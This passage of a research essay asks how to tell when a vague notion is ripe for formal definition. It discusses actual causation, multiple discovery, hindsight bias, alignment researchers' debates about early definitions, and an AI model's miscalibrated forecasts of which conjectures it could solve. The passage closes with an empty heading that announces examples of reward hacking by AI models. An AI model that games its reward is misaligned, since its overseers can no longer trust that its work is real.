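The 2015 version also changed some other answers. Suppose that lightning and a dropped match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. Each is a cause under the earlier definitions, but under the new one only the two together are. Halpern says that what people call a cause is often part of a cause under his definition.

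One counterexample defeats all three definitions. Suppose the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has put in the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. Without the antidote there would have been no poison, and Victim would have survived anyway. But if we hold the poisoning fixed, Victim survives only because of the antidote. The definitions therefore count the antidote as a cause of survival, which most people find unreasonable.

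### Too many possible cases

In *Actual causation: a stone soup essay* (2010), Clark Glymour and eight colleagues objected that philosophers were choosing between definitions by consulting their intuitions about a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and that larger cases kept producing new puzzles.

The number of cases grows quickly with the number of factors. A rule for a yes-or-no outcome must specify the outcome for every combination of the factors' values. Two yes-or-no factors have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. Three factors allow 256 rules, four allow 65,536, and five allow about 4.3 billion. Many of these differ only in how we label the factors and their values, but treating those as the same rule still leaves more than half a million for five factors. This count also leaves out intermediate events, such as whose rock hits, which decided the answer for Suzy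 and Billy.

In one of Glymour and colleagues' examples, five people on a ranch vote on whether to hold a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all agree against the first, the first voter's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote for the round-up and the other three vote against it, so the round-up wins. Under the earlier definitions, all five votes are causes of this result, including the three against. Under the 2015 definition, only the first vote is a cause. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes are causes, and he gets that answer only by adding variables for which part of the rule was used.

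Halpern's 2008 paper gives more evidence for the objection. The legal scholar Richard Wright had proposed that a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the effect. Halpern proved that his own version of this test agrees with the 2005 definition under conditions that hold in every example he and Pearl had used. But the two definitions are not equivalent, since a cause under his version of Wright's test is always a single event. Researchers therefore could not use these standard examples to choose between the definitions.

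A short list of examples would matter less if there were another argument for a definition. Turing did not need to test many functions, because he argued from what a person calculating on paper can do. Halpern and Pearl wrote in 2005 that the best ways to judge a definition are its intuitive appeal and how well it handles examples. In 2015, Halpern wrote that he knew "no way to argue convincingly" that any definition is the right one. There is also no proof in which a counterexample could expose a false step, as there was in Lakatos's account of polyhedra.

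### The effects of interventions

Researchers using the same tools made much more progress on a related problem, which was to predict the effect of an intervention from data on a population in which nobody had intervened.

In an invented example, half of all patients with a disease have a severe case. With a drug, 90% of mild cases and 50% of severe ones recover, compared with 80% and 40% without it. If doctors give the drug to 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated patients. The drug looks harmful, even though 70% of all patients would recover if everyone took it and 60% would if nobody did.

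In 1995 Pearl proposed three rules for calculating the effects of interventions using a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which. Each rule applies when certain variables are independent in a version of the graph with some arrows removed.

1. We can add or drop an observation.
2. We can replace an action with an observation, or the reverse.
3. We can add or drop an action.

In the example, severity influences both treatment and recovery. Among patients with equally severe cases, the second rule lets us replace "if we gave the drug" with "if we observe that the patient took it". By the third rule, giving the drug does not change how many cases were severe to begin with. The recovery rate if everyone took the drug is therefore 1/2 × 90% + 1/2 × 50% = 70%.

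Pearl proved that the rules never give a wrong answer and conjectured that they are complete, meaning that they can derive every effect that the graph and the data determine. Two groups independently proved the conjecture in 2006, both building on earlier work by Jin Tian and Pearl. One proof is in Shpitser and Pearl's *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*, and the other is in Huang and Valtorta's *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*. Huang and Valtorta already had a procedure that finds every such effect, and they showed that Pearl's rules can reproduce each of its steps.

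A completeness proof was possible because there was an exact standard for when the graph and the data determine an effect. They do if every model with that graph and those data gives the effect the same value. Nobody has a comparable standard for what a definition of actual causation should include.

### Three explanations for the disagreement

One explanation is that people's judgements depend on what they consider normal. The fire starts if there is lightning or a dropped match, and Victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote. Both conditions hold in each case, so the two models have the same form. A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat the lightning and the antidote alike, but most people don't. Halpern concluded in 2008 that causality involves more than structural equations. He and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock later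 proposed ignoring contingencies that are less normal than what happened, such as an unexpected poisoning.

This is strong evidence, provided the simple models are right. But we can also separate the two cases by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralizes any poison. If we imagine that the coffee was poisoned but keep this variable at its actual value, meaning that the antidote neutralizes nothing, Victim dies even with the antidote. The antidote is therefore not a cause under any of the three definitions. Halpern and Pearl think it is an advantage that the answer depends on the model, because real disputes are often about which description of events is better. The drawback is that when the answer is wrong, one can blame either the definition or the model. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, therefore ask what makes a model appropriate.

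Another explanation is that "cause" covers several notions. Suppose 80 kilograms of pollutant will kill the fish in a river, and one company dumps 100 kilograms while another dumps 60. Only the first company's pollution makes a difference, but the law would typically call the second a contributing cause. Halpern isn't sure what the right answer is and suggests measuring responsibility and blame separately. Pearl had already distinguished actual from contributory causes in 2000. Still, people agree about Suzy and Billy without asking who deserves blame, so separating these notions would not remove every difficulty.

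A third possibility is that the right mathematical tool is missing. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) point out that the Halpern-Pearl definition cannot handle causes that involve "or", "not" or people's beliefs. They extend it to any model in which we can say what would have happened otherwise. This removes a limitation, but generalizing the definition does not show whether the original was right.

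### Where the question stands in 2026

Researchers now have a common point of reference in the Halpern-Pearl definition, which Halpern and Pass call perhaps the most prominent one. Some differently worded definitions are equivalent to it. For example, the definition in *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) matches Halpern's whenever the model contains no causal loops.

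They are not much closer to agreeing that it is correct. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reviews four leading versions of the definition's central clause, argues that none should be the definition of actual causation, and describes the cycle of proposals and counterexamples as ongoing. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) adds two more definitions, for systems that change both continuously and in steps, and proves them equivalent. As with the early definitions of random sequences, their equivalence does not show that either matches the informal notion.

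By 2001, actual causation already showed three of the proposed signs of ripeness. Philosophers had a large stock of examples, lawyers and AI researchers wanted a definition, and structural equations were available. Rival accounts also partly converged. Hitchcock's 2001 definition, like Halpern's from 2015, tests whether an event makes a difference while other variables stay at their actual values. But Hitchcock's considers only one causal path at a time, so it fails when an event works through two paths and either is enough. Multiple discovery was the weakest sign, because researchers kept finding similar definitions that gave different answers. Actual causation still has no accepted formalization after 25 years, so it counts as a false positive for examples, demand and available mathematics, even when all three occur together.

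## How often discoveries are made twice, and what hindsight does to the record

If researchers make nearly every discovery more than once, a multiple discovery is weak evidence that a particular problem was ripe. Multiple discovery does seem to distinguish computability, for which several researchers had arrived at equivalent definitions by 1936, from actual causation, for which researchers kept proposing definitions that disagreed. But in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", including those that appear to have only one discoverer. He called these apparent exceptions singletons and thought that they, not multiples, needed a special explanation.

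### Merton's argument from the fear of rivals

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become almost inevitable once people have the necessary knowledge and tools and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. Ripe problems that attract attention therefore produce multiple independent discoveries. Part of his evidence was a list of 148 such cases that Ogburn and Thomas (1922) compiled in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. He also noted that many people, including Auguste Comte and Friedrich Engels, had independently suggested the same hypothesis.

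Most discoveries have only one known discoverer, but Merton argued that in many cases other researchers were working on the same discovery and gave up, or never announced their work, once one of them published. As evidence, he cited researchers' habits of keeping early work secret in case a rival gets there first, publishing too soon to establish a claim, and quarreling bitterly over priority. John Hedley Brooke, writing in the London Review of Books, counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments.

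The behaviour shows that researchers expect rivals, but not how often those rivals would have succeeded, since a few famous cases could make everyone nervous. The idea of a forestalled multiple also makes the thesis hard to test, because any discovery made only once can be explained as one. Merton himself wrote that inevitability holds only under "still, poorly identified, conditions". Historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed.

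Agreement doesn't guarantee that a result is right. Merton mentioned that researchers have sometimes made the same error independently. Similarly, Copeland, Reichenbach and Popper proposed equivalent definitions of randomness that turned out to be too weak.

### Why a list gives no rate

Ogburn and Thomas found 148 discoveries that people had made more than once. Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that lists of this kind show only that duplication is possible, because nobody compiling them tries to survey all ideas. The 148 cases would support Merton's thesis if there had been only 200 discoveries in all, but duplication would be rare if there had been 100,000.

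Anyone compiling a list of repeated discoveries also has to decide what counts as independent. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) surveys fields that use the same mathematics for systems close to an abrupt change, such as power grids near a cascade of failures. Between six and twelve of the fields count as convergent discoveries, depending on how strictly one defines independence. The neuroscience work, for example, is among the clearest cases, but the researchers cited an earlier physicist.

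*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) collects many examples of duplicate discoveries, including Kazimierz Kuratowski's theorem about which networks people can draw on a flat surface without crossing lines, and Cook's theorem, a founding result about the P versus NP problem. Two people can prove the same theorem only if they already have exact definitions of its terms, so we can't assume that formalizations are duplicated as often as theorems are.

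### Five attempts to measure the rate

Clancy reviews several studies that can compare the number of repeated discoveries with some kind of total. Hagstrom surveyed academics, Hill and Stein studied the structures of proteins, and Painter and co-authors looked for new technical terms. Bikard searched for pairs of papers that later authors treat as equivalent. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds counted patent interferences, the proceedings that used to determine which of two American applicants had invented something first.

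| Study | Material | What counted as duplication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | 1,947 academics in 1966 | somebody else had already published the respondent's current project | 1.2% of respondents |
| Hill and Stein | protein structures, 1999–2017 | separate teams worked on the same or a closely related protein | 2.9% of proteins |
| Painter and co-authors | 3,488 new terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | more than one paper introduced the term in the same year | 197 terms, or 5.6% |
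| Bikard | 29.3 million biomedical papers | later authors often cited two papers together in one parenthesis | 10,927 pairs |
| Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds | about 6.3 million successful patent applications | the patent office issued an interference decision | 1,329 decisions, or about 0.02% |

Hagstrom's respondents were still working on their projects. If they were halfway through on average, the risk over a whole project is about twice 1.2%, or roughly 2.5%. The fear Merton described could still be reasonable, because someone who carries out 40 projects at that risk has about a 64% chance that a rival will reach a result first at least once. Among Hagstrom's respondents, 63% said that this had happened to them.

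Hill and Stein had the most complete data. Structural biologists normally submit a finished model to the Protein Data Bank before they publish, and the bank usually keeps it confidential until then, so Hill and Stein could see when two teams had unknowingly worked on the same structure. But everyone in the field knows what it means to determine a protein's structure. People trying to formalize a vague notion may not agree on what they are looking for, so Hill and Stein's 2.9% may not apply to them.

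The other figures are harder to interpret. Painter and co-authors' 5.6% is probably too high, because one author can introduce a term in two papers in the same year. Clancy thinks 2–3% is also plausible there. Bikard's method misses duplicates unless later authors cite both papers often enough and the full text of the citing papers is available. It also depends on how scientists share credit. Bikard explains in INSEAD Knowledge that journals sometimes print very similar papers next to each other so that both teams get recognition, but there is no such arrangement for technological inventions. Patent interferences also miss inventors who search the existing patents, find their idea there and never apply.

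In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) analysed over 40 million journal articles and came closer to Merton's view, concluding that breakthroughs emerge as multiples. They counted papers as multiples if each independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later authors cited the new paper instead of the old one. This test can be applied to the whole literature, but two papers can displace the same predecessor with different ideas.

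The disruption index they used has other weaknesses. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), a single missing citation can move a paper from one end of the scale to the other. The index can also hide a simultaneous discovery if one of the papers cites the other.

### From simultaneous to eventual discovery

Two people rarely finish the same work at the same time, but Clancy estimates how likely it is that somebody else would make the discovery later. Suppose a researcher's project takes a year, and there is a 3% chance that somebody else will publish the idea during that year. If the researcher gives up and the chance stays at 3% a year, the probability that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. With a 2% chance, it is 67%. If the project takes two years and the 2–3% risk covers the whole project, the probability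 is 74–82%.

On these figures, most ideas that one person abandons would stay undiscovered for at least two decades, so discovery is far from inevitable. But the calculation assumes that the annual chance of discovery never changes and is the same for every idea. The second assumption matters a great deal. Suppose, for example, that 10% of ideas have a 21% chance of discovery each year and the other 90% have a 1% chance. The average is still 3%, but after 20 years fewer than 1% of the first group would remain undiscovered, compared with 82% of the second.

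The evidence suggests that some ideas are more likely than others to be discovered more than once. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein structure would attract, using only information available before work on it began. Proteins with higher estimates drew many more teams, and the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Papers on proteins that more than one team had solved received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Clancy concludes that an idea people can recognize as important has a good chance of being discovered more than once. If ideas each have a 10% chance of being discovered in a given year, for example, only 12% remain undiscovered after 20 years.

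*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* lists about 190 historically important inventions made between 1800 and 1970. For 72 of them, or 38%, more than one inventor succeeded or came close. That is far above the 2–3% for ordinary papers, although the count includes near-successes and depends on many judgements about who had copied whom. Lemley goes further in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, arguing that separate teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time.

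Multiple discovery may reflect how many people wanted an answer as much as whether the answer was within reach. Several people had a reason to work on computability because Hilbert had made the decision problem famous. By contrast, hardly anyone in 1940 thought that defining an individual random sequence was important, and nobody is known to have followed up Wald's hint for more than 20 years.

Another reason accepted discoveries are so often multiples, according to Merton, is that scientists are more likely to notice a result when several people announce it. Since duplication can help a definition gain acceptance, a history of accepted definitions will overrepresent multiples, even if duplication is no more common among ripe problems than among others.

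### What happens when researchers can't communicate

If ripeness made discoveries inevitable, two groups of scientists cut off from each other should keep finding the same things. Clancy describes two periods that come close to testing this. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's work fell by 85% from its prewar level. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that the titles became less alike each year until the war ended.

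Soviet and American mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, an American, had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet colleague about it and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. Borjas and Doran, who studied the period after the Soviet collapse, describe whole fields that Kolmogorov and his students had developed much further than anyone in the United States.

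These cases count against the strongest version of Merton's thesis, but titles show what people worked on, not what they would have found. Some of the most important ideas may also have crossed the border, or people on both sides may have discovered them independently. Clancy says it would be useful to check how many of the most cited Soviet results had American counterparts.

### Multiples by chance

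Multiples would occur even if no problem were ever riper than another. The psychologist Dean Simonton studied models in which they arise by chance in the late 1970s. He argued that the relative numbers of double, triple and larger multiples in the published lists fit a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare independent events happen together.

In a simple model, 1,000 researchers each pick one of 1,000 equally easy problems at random and solve it. On average, 368 problems remain unsolved, 368 are solved by one researcher, 184 by two, 61 by three and 19 by four or more. So 264 of the 632 solved problems, or 42%, are multiples, meaning they were solved more than once. With only 60 researchers, about 58 problems are solved and fewer than two of them are multiples. That rate, about 3%, is close to what Hill and Stein found for proteins.

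A model like this shows that neither a long list of multiples nor a rate of 3% is evidence for ripeness, though it doesn't rule ripeness out. Li and colleagues found that some discoveries have far more duplicates than a Poisson distribution predicts. This is evidence against a model in which all problems are equally attractive, but it doesn't establish ripeness, because a fashionable problem can attract many researchers even if it is no easier than the others.

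### Did twelve people discover the conservation of energy?

Before counting a multiple discovery, someone has to decide whether the discoverers found the same thing. In 1959 the historian Thomas Kuhn asked why so many people had arrived at the conservation of energy between 1830 and 1850. He named twelve of them and traced their work to the growing number of known processes that turn one form of energy into another, to interest in engines, and to a German philosophical tradition that looked for unity in nature.

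The historian Yehuda Elkana argued that the scientists credited with discovering energy conservation had worked on different problems and found different things. James Joule measured how much mechanical work it takes to warm water by a given amount. Hermann von Helmholtz derived a mathematical principle from mechanics. Michael Faraday believed that the forces of nature could turn into one another. Physicists can now describe all of these as parts of one law, but only by using a concept of energy that they settled later.

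Kuhn had acknowledged that the twelve did not all say the same thing, so he and Elkana disagreed more about what to call the documents than about what they said. Elkana's point matters more for someone looking for signs of ripeness, because an observer at the end of 1847, the year Helmholtz published his derivation, would have seen a measurement, a derivation and a philosophical conviction. The observer would have needed to already have the concept that these were supposed to predict in order to recognize them as one discovery.

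In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, the molecular geneticist Gunther Stent writes that multiple discoveries are "rarely, if ever, identical". He thought that if James Watson and Francis Crick had not found the structure of DNA in 1953, one person would have found the double strand, another the bonds between the strands and others the pairing of the bases, while several more published mistakes. The same knowledge would have arrived in pieces over months or years. Such pieces might give some advance warning of a discovery, but at the time they would be mixed with errors that looked just as promising.

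### Discoveries that came too early or too late

Stent's 1972 article also concerns discoveries that scientists ignored when they first appeared. Calling such a discovery "ahead of its time" explains nothing if the phrase only means that people ignored it. Stent therefore proposed a separate test, by which a discovery is premature if people can't connect its implications to generally accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps.

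His main example was Oswald Avery's demonstration in 1944 that genes are made of DNA. Biologists knew about the result but did little with it. At a symposium in 1950 on the first 50 years of genetics, only one of 20 essayists made more than a passing reference to it. Many still thought DNA was the same four units repeated in a fixed order, which could not carry hereditary information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the units vary between species. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase published further evidence for DNA's role in heredity in 1952, biologists accepted it almost immediately.

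Stent thought people could also apply his test to the present. In 1972 some psychologists claimed that an animal could acquire a memory from an injection of tissue extract from a trained animal. Stent called the idea premature "whether true or false", since nobody could connect it with what was known about the brain. He added that other researchers had found the experiments hard to repeat. The test may therefore be usable in advance, but it does not distinguish a true idea that has come too early from a false one.

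The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg described the opposite case in *Postmature scientific discovery?* (1986). They called a discovery postmature if scientists are surprised that nobody made it earlier, and they gave three conditions.

- Scientists could have made the discovery earlier with the methods they had.
- They would have understood it.
- They could have appreciated what followed from it.

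Their case was Lederberg's own discovery with Edward Tatum in 1946 that bacteria can exchange genes. They judged that the experiment had been possible in principle by 1908, but biologists had long classified bacteria as organisms that reproduce only by splitting in two. Martinus Beijerinck, who had suitable methods and knew about plant breeding, accepted this too and did not look for gene exchange. The delay may have been partly unavoidable. With the techniques of 1946, scientists can observe the exchange in only about 5% of *E. coli* strains, so someone who tried one strain in 1908 would very probably have found nothing.

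Unlike Stent, Zuckerman and Lederberg held that both premature and postmature discoveries "can be recognized only by retrospection". They considered the neglect of a premature discovery a historical fact, but the claim that scientists could have made a postmature one earlier a conjecture. Fréchet made such a conjecture in 1937 when he said that the elements of Kolmogorov's axioms had been available since 1909. Another is the claim that mathematicians could have stated Martin-Löf's definition of randomness by 1940. Both may be correct, but the people making them already knew which elements to look for.

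### How knowing the outcome changes the estimate

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in experiments published in 1975. In one, people read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. Those not told the outcome gave a British victory an average probability of about 34%. Those who read the same description plus a sentence saying that the British had won gave a British victory about 57%. Fischhoff told other groups that one of the other outcomes had occurred, and they too gave that outcome a higher probability than the people who had not been told the result.

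In later experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, or as other people who didn't know it would. Participants still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. So telling people to ignore the outcome is not enough to remove the effect, now known as hindsight bias.

Fischhoff's participants judged short descriptions of unfamiliar events, and historians of mathematics know far more about their subject. But historians also choose which facts to include, knowing which definition succeeded. Zuckerman and Lederberg tried to limit the effect of hindsight by checking Lederberg's memories against documents from the time. Documents can show what people knew and believed, but somebody still has to judge how likely success was.

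### Parallel attempts as an earlier sign

By the time a discovery has been made twice, it is too late to predict it, so only unfinished or failed attempts could give earlier warning. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* counts such attempts. Besides the 72 inventions with more than one success or near-success, another 33 had only serious attempts that failed or descriptions of a mechanism that could plausibly have worked.

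Some of these attempts came long before the invention. People in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831, the year Cyrus McCormick first operated his in the United States. Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a kind of transistor in 1926, 22 years before Bell Laboratories applied to patent its own. He almost certainly could not have built a working one with the materials of the 1920s. An observer who took his patent as a sign that the transistor was ripe for invention would have been about two decades early.

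The list contains only inventions that eventually succeeded, so it can't show how often such attempts fail. It also leaves out attempts based on ideas that could not have worked, such as using alchemy to turn lead into ammonia. That is reasonable when counting multiples, but deciding which ideas to leave out takes later knowledge, so an observer at the time would have had to count many of the hopeless attempts too. For example, the decades of parallel work on actual causation could still either succeed or prove hopeless.

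Secrecy makes parallel attempts at a discovery harder to see. If Merton was right about the fear of being beaten to a discovery, researchers hide their early work most carefully when they believe rivals are close. Outsiders would then learn least about parallel attempts just when they were most likely to succeed.

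## How researchers judge whether a vague problem can be attacked

Researchers often have to choose problems without knowing how far their rivals have got. Several well-known scientists have offered rules of thumb for choosing. Each rule relies on something a researcher can look for before starting, so each is in effect a proposed sign that a problem is ripe.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician who worked at Bell Laboratories, argued in a 1986 talk that a problem is important only if there is a reasonable attack on it. Time travel would have enormous consequences, but he did not call it important because nobody knew how to begin. Following his rule means looking for a usable method, which is similar to looking for enabling mathematics.

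The immunologist Peter Medawar called research "the art of the soluble". Taylor (1991), in *Proper Studies and the Art of the Soluble*, quotes him as writing that good scientists study the most important problems they think they can solve. This relies on scientists' confidence in their own abilities, which outsiders can't easily check. In a later, more specific remark, from *Advice To A Young Scientist Quotes*, Medawar explained that scientists make a problem soluble by finding ways to get at it, and that quantifying helps. Telephone engineers could quantify their problem early on, but people who study actual causation still can't quantify theirs.

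Polya (1957), in *How to Solve It*, advised anyone stuck on a problem to look for an easier related one, perhaps by dropping part of the condition the answer must meet. By 1930, logicians had solved easier versions of the decision problem, each limited to a restricted kind of formula. Actual causation also has easy cases, but agreement about them has not led to a general definition.

Pólya also suggested asking whether a problem's condition is sufficient to determine the answer, insufficient, redundant or contradictory. Bertrand's phrase "at random" was insufficient to determine one answer, and no sequence of tosses could satisfy von Mises's axioms for a fair coin if every selection rule was allowed. People could see these faults only because someone had written the conditions down.

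Some successful scientists had no reasonable attack on their problems when they began. The chemist Max Perutz wrote in *true science*, a review of Medawar's advice in the London Review of Books, that Fred Sanger and Dorothy Hodgkin set out to find insulin's chemical formula and three-dimensional structure without any clear idea how they would do it. Sanger invented new chemical methods for problems others had thought hopeless. Brouwer likewise invented the methods for his theorem on dimension while working on it.

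Hamming, Medawar and Perutz all drew on successful careers. We don't know how many people tried an attack that looked reasonable and failed, and hindsight makes a good choice of problem look more obvious than it was.

### Whether to define early

Alignment researchers disagree about how soon to try to formally define notions such as agency. Many describe their work as deconfusion, which means making a muddled idea clear enough to reason about without contradiction.

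Some researchers trained in mathematics or theoretical computer science warn of a mistake they have made themselves. A researcher tires of inconclusive arguments, writes down an ad hoc definition and starts proving things about it. The proofs feel like progress, so the researcher stops checking whether the definition fits the original idea. To avoid this, a researcher can list clear examples and non-examples before using any mathematics, build several toy models that contradict one another, or assume a new definition is wrong and look for where it fails.

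Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematics of agents, keeps an idea vague until it takes its final formal shape. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, recommends working out what one use of a concept requires, then doing the same for other uses and unifying the results. He generally doesn't expect a good definition from fewer than three uses, and compares the process to triangulating a point on a map.

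Description length fits Wentworth's advice well, since Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin reached essentially the same measure with three different uses in mind. But Shannon needed only one use, and actual causation has no agreed definition despite having at least three.

Other alignment researchers defend early definitions, including ones that will not last. They think anyone who fully understands a concept can define it formally in a way that readers will recognize as the original idea, so trying to write the definition tests how well one understands the concept. They compare this to writing a computer program that has a certain property. The program may be useless, but a person who can't write it learns that their understanding is incomplete. Researchers who test themselves this way will produce many definitions that look premature or even unnecessary, but they will not have wasted their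 time.

The successful cases support this argument. Ackermann and Martin-Löf both made progress by showing that an exact definition failed. Informal descriptions of calculation and randomness were too vague to be refuted so clearly.

The two sides agree on several points. Those who warn of the trap accept that someone who completely understands a concept should be able to write it as a mathematical model. They also encourage philosophers and social scientists, who may be suspicious of mathematics, to use more of it. Those who defend early definitions accept that a definition can miss the concept, and that the prestige of mathematics may lead people to produce too many definitions.

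Researchers differ mainly over what to test a definition against. Cautious researchers test it against an application, so they accept that a partly informal idea can be good enough for a particular purpose. Others test whether it captures the essence of the idea, so they hold that a concept without a formal definition is never completely clear. This disagreement resembles the choice between fruitfulness and similarity in Carnap's criteria.

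### The dispute over "pre-paradigmatic"

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. The word comes from Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean roughly a shared set of questions, methods and standards for judging answers. Computer scientists who study computational complexity share a paradigm, so they can usually tell what kind of result a paper contains and why it matters without knowing who wrote it. Readers of alignment research often have to know the author's school of thought first.

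People draw conflicting advice from the label. Wentworth concludes that researchers should put a lot of effort into explaining their assumptions and tools to one another. His critics reply that, according to Kuhn, an approach becomes a paradigm by solving a few problems that the whole field already considers pressing, so they think researchers should find out which problems their rivals care about and solve those.

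Others object to the word itself. In a debate about research on the inner workings of neural networks, they pointed out that a field can have a dominant but bad paradigm, and they preferred to say that the field lacks good paradigms. Defenders replied that fields in this condition have enough in common to need a name. Still others doubt that alignment should seek a single paradigm, because researchers might settle on the wrong definition of the problem too soon.

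In a discussion with Alex_Altair about how a field gets its first paradigm, Elizabeth defines a paradigm as a single solution to problems that people had thought unrelated, as plate tectonics explained both mountains and magnetic stripes on the ocean floor. Altair expects the mathematical study of agents to get its paradigm when someone publishes a framework and readers agree that it is right. Altair thinks Turing's and Shannon's definitions succeeded largely this way. This account fits Gödel's response to Turing better than the slow acceptance of Kolmogorov's axioms, but in either case the agreement comes too late to be a sign that a problem is ripe for formalization.

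*Open Problems Create Paradigms* offers a test that people could use earlier. It argues that a well-posed open problem gives a field much of what a paradigm provides. Newcomers learn why the question matters and where to start, and whoever solves it wins recognition. Most importantly, anyone who understands the problem can recognize a solution. This last condition is hard to meet. If you asked 50 researchers whether a proposed answer solved embedded agency, the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, they would probably disagree.

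Actual causation rightly fails this test, because people can often recognize a counterexample to a definition but have no agreed standard for a correct one. The result for computability is less clear. Fifty logicians in 1930 would probably have agreed on whether a proposed decision method worked, but not on whether a proof had ruled out every method. So a field sometimes can't agree on what counts as a solution until it has the formalization.

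### How well forecasts turn out

Nobody appears to have asked researchers to predict which vague notions would soon have accepted definitions and then checked the predictions. Anecdotes, such as Church's mistaken doubts about the predecessor function, don't give a success rate. The closest evidence concerns open conjectures, which, unlike vague notions, are supposed to be exact already.

One approach ignores expert judgement and looks at how long past conjectures took to prove. *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) gives a best guess of a 1% chance of proof each year, before allowing for growth in the number of mathematicians. At that rate, a conjecture has an 18% chance of being proved within 20 years. The estimate is rough, since the number of mathematicians has changed greatly over the period and about half a dozen solved conjectures fit the model badly.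 A similar estimate for vague notions would be even harder, because it is often unclear when people first saw a notion as a problem or accepted a definition.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested how well an AI model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, could forecast which conjectures it would settle. The model listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved spaces using differential equations. It estimated its chance of settling each one and included only those with at least a 50% chance. It then worked on them for about three weeks. The researchers excluded eight that already had solutions and five with faulty statements, which left 87.

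| Forecast probability | Conjectures | Average forecast | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90% | 0 |

The forecasts implied that the model would solve about 54 of the 87 conjectures, but it solved nine. Forecasting 50% for every conjecture would have scored better on the usual measure of accuracy. The forecasts were more useful for ranking the conjectures. A randomly chosen solved conjecture had a 71% chance of having a higher forecast than a randomly chosen unsolved one, compared with 50% for guessing. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of at least 75%, a success rate of 24%, compared with 10% for all the conjectures. These figures are uncertain because there were so few successes and some of the conjectures were closely related.

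The model often reduced a conjecture to a simpler statement and treated the reduction as nearly a proof. For example, it gave one conjecture a 90% chance, but the reduction left inequalities that it could not prove. People who follow Pólya's advice can make the same mistake, since a more accessible related problem may leave out the hard part. Khaitan and colleagues say that mathematicians also misjudge their chances and often spend years on problems with no end in sight, but their paper does not measure how often this happens.

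*Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) gives another comparison, for a set of open problems from FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems for testing AI. Each problem had a grade before anyone solved it. Solutions exist for 6 of the 22 problems in one grade, 2 of 18 in another, 1 of 6 in a third and 1 of 3 in the last. These results are weak evidence of how well experts can predict success, because a grade is not a forecast and the two smallest groups contain only nine problems between them.

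### Trying definitions when proof is cheap

With AI systems, trying a definition could take less effort than arguing about whether the time is right for one. Many mathematicians now write definitions and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. They call this translation "formalization" too, but it usually starts from a notion that already has an exact definition on paper. One writer says that automatic translation into Lean began to work in earnest in 2026. A Lean user who lacks a proof can write "sorry" in its place and carry on, to explore what would follow from the unproved claim.

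If proofs took little effort, a researcher could write several definitions of a notion and ask an AI system which of them are equivalent and whether anything satisfies each one. A system that quickly did the kind of testing Kleene did by hand would strengthen the case for writing definitions early, because a failed attempt would waste much less work.

But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. Two of the answers that Khaitan and colleagues excluded were correct for the problems as written, but only because the problems omitted conditions. One problem allowed a constant to be zero, which left its equation with no real content. Three other problems turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions.

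Khaitan and colleagues also checked whether the Lean statements matched the original conjectures. One AI model translated each statement back into English, and another compared the result with the source. This check caught two errors in an early draft. One statement lacked a change of scale needed to keep one of its assumptions from being empty, and another was missing part of its conclusion.

This check needs an original statement for comparison, and a vague notion has only examples and intuitions. An AI system could produce many more awkward cases, but people would still have to judge them, and in actual causation they often disagree. Easier proof therefore helps researchers test whether definitions are consistent or equivalent, but not whether they match the informal notion. It may even increase the risk of settling on a definition too early. A long list of theorems, which Carnap took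 as a mark of fruitfulness, would be weaker evidence that a definition is good if an AI system could produce such a list for almost any definition.

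## Reward hacking: a growing supply of examples from AI models

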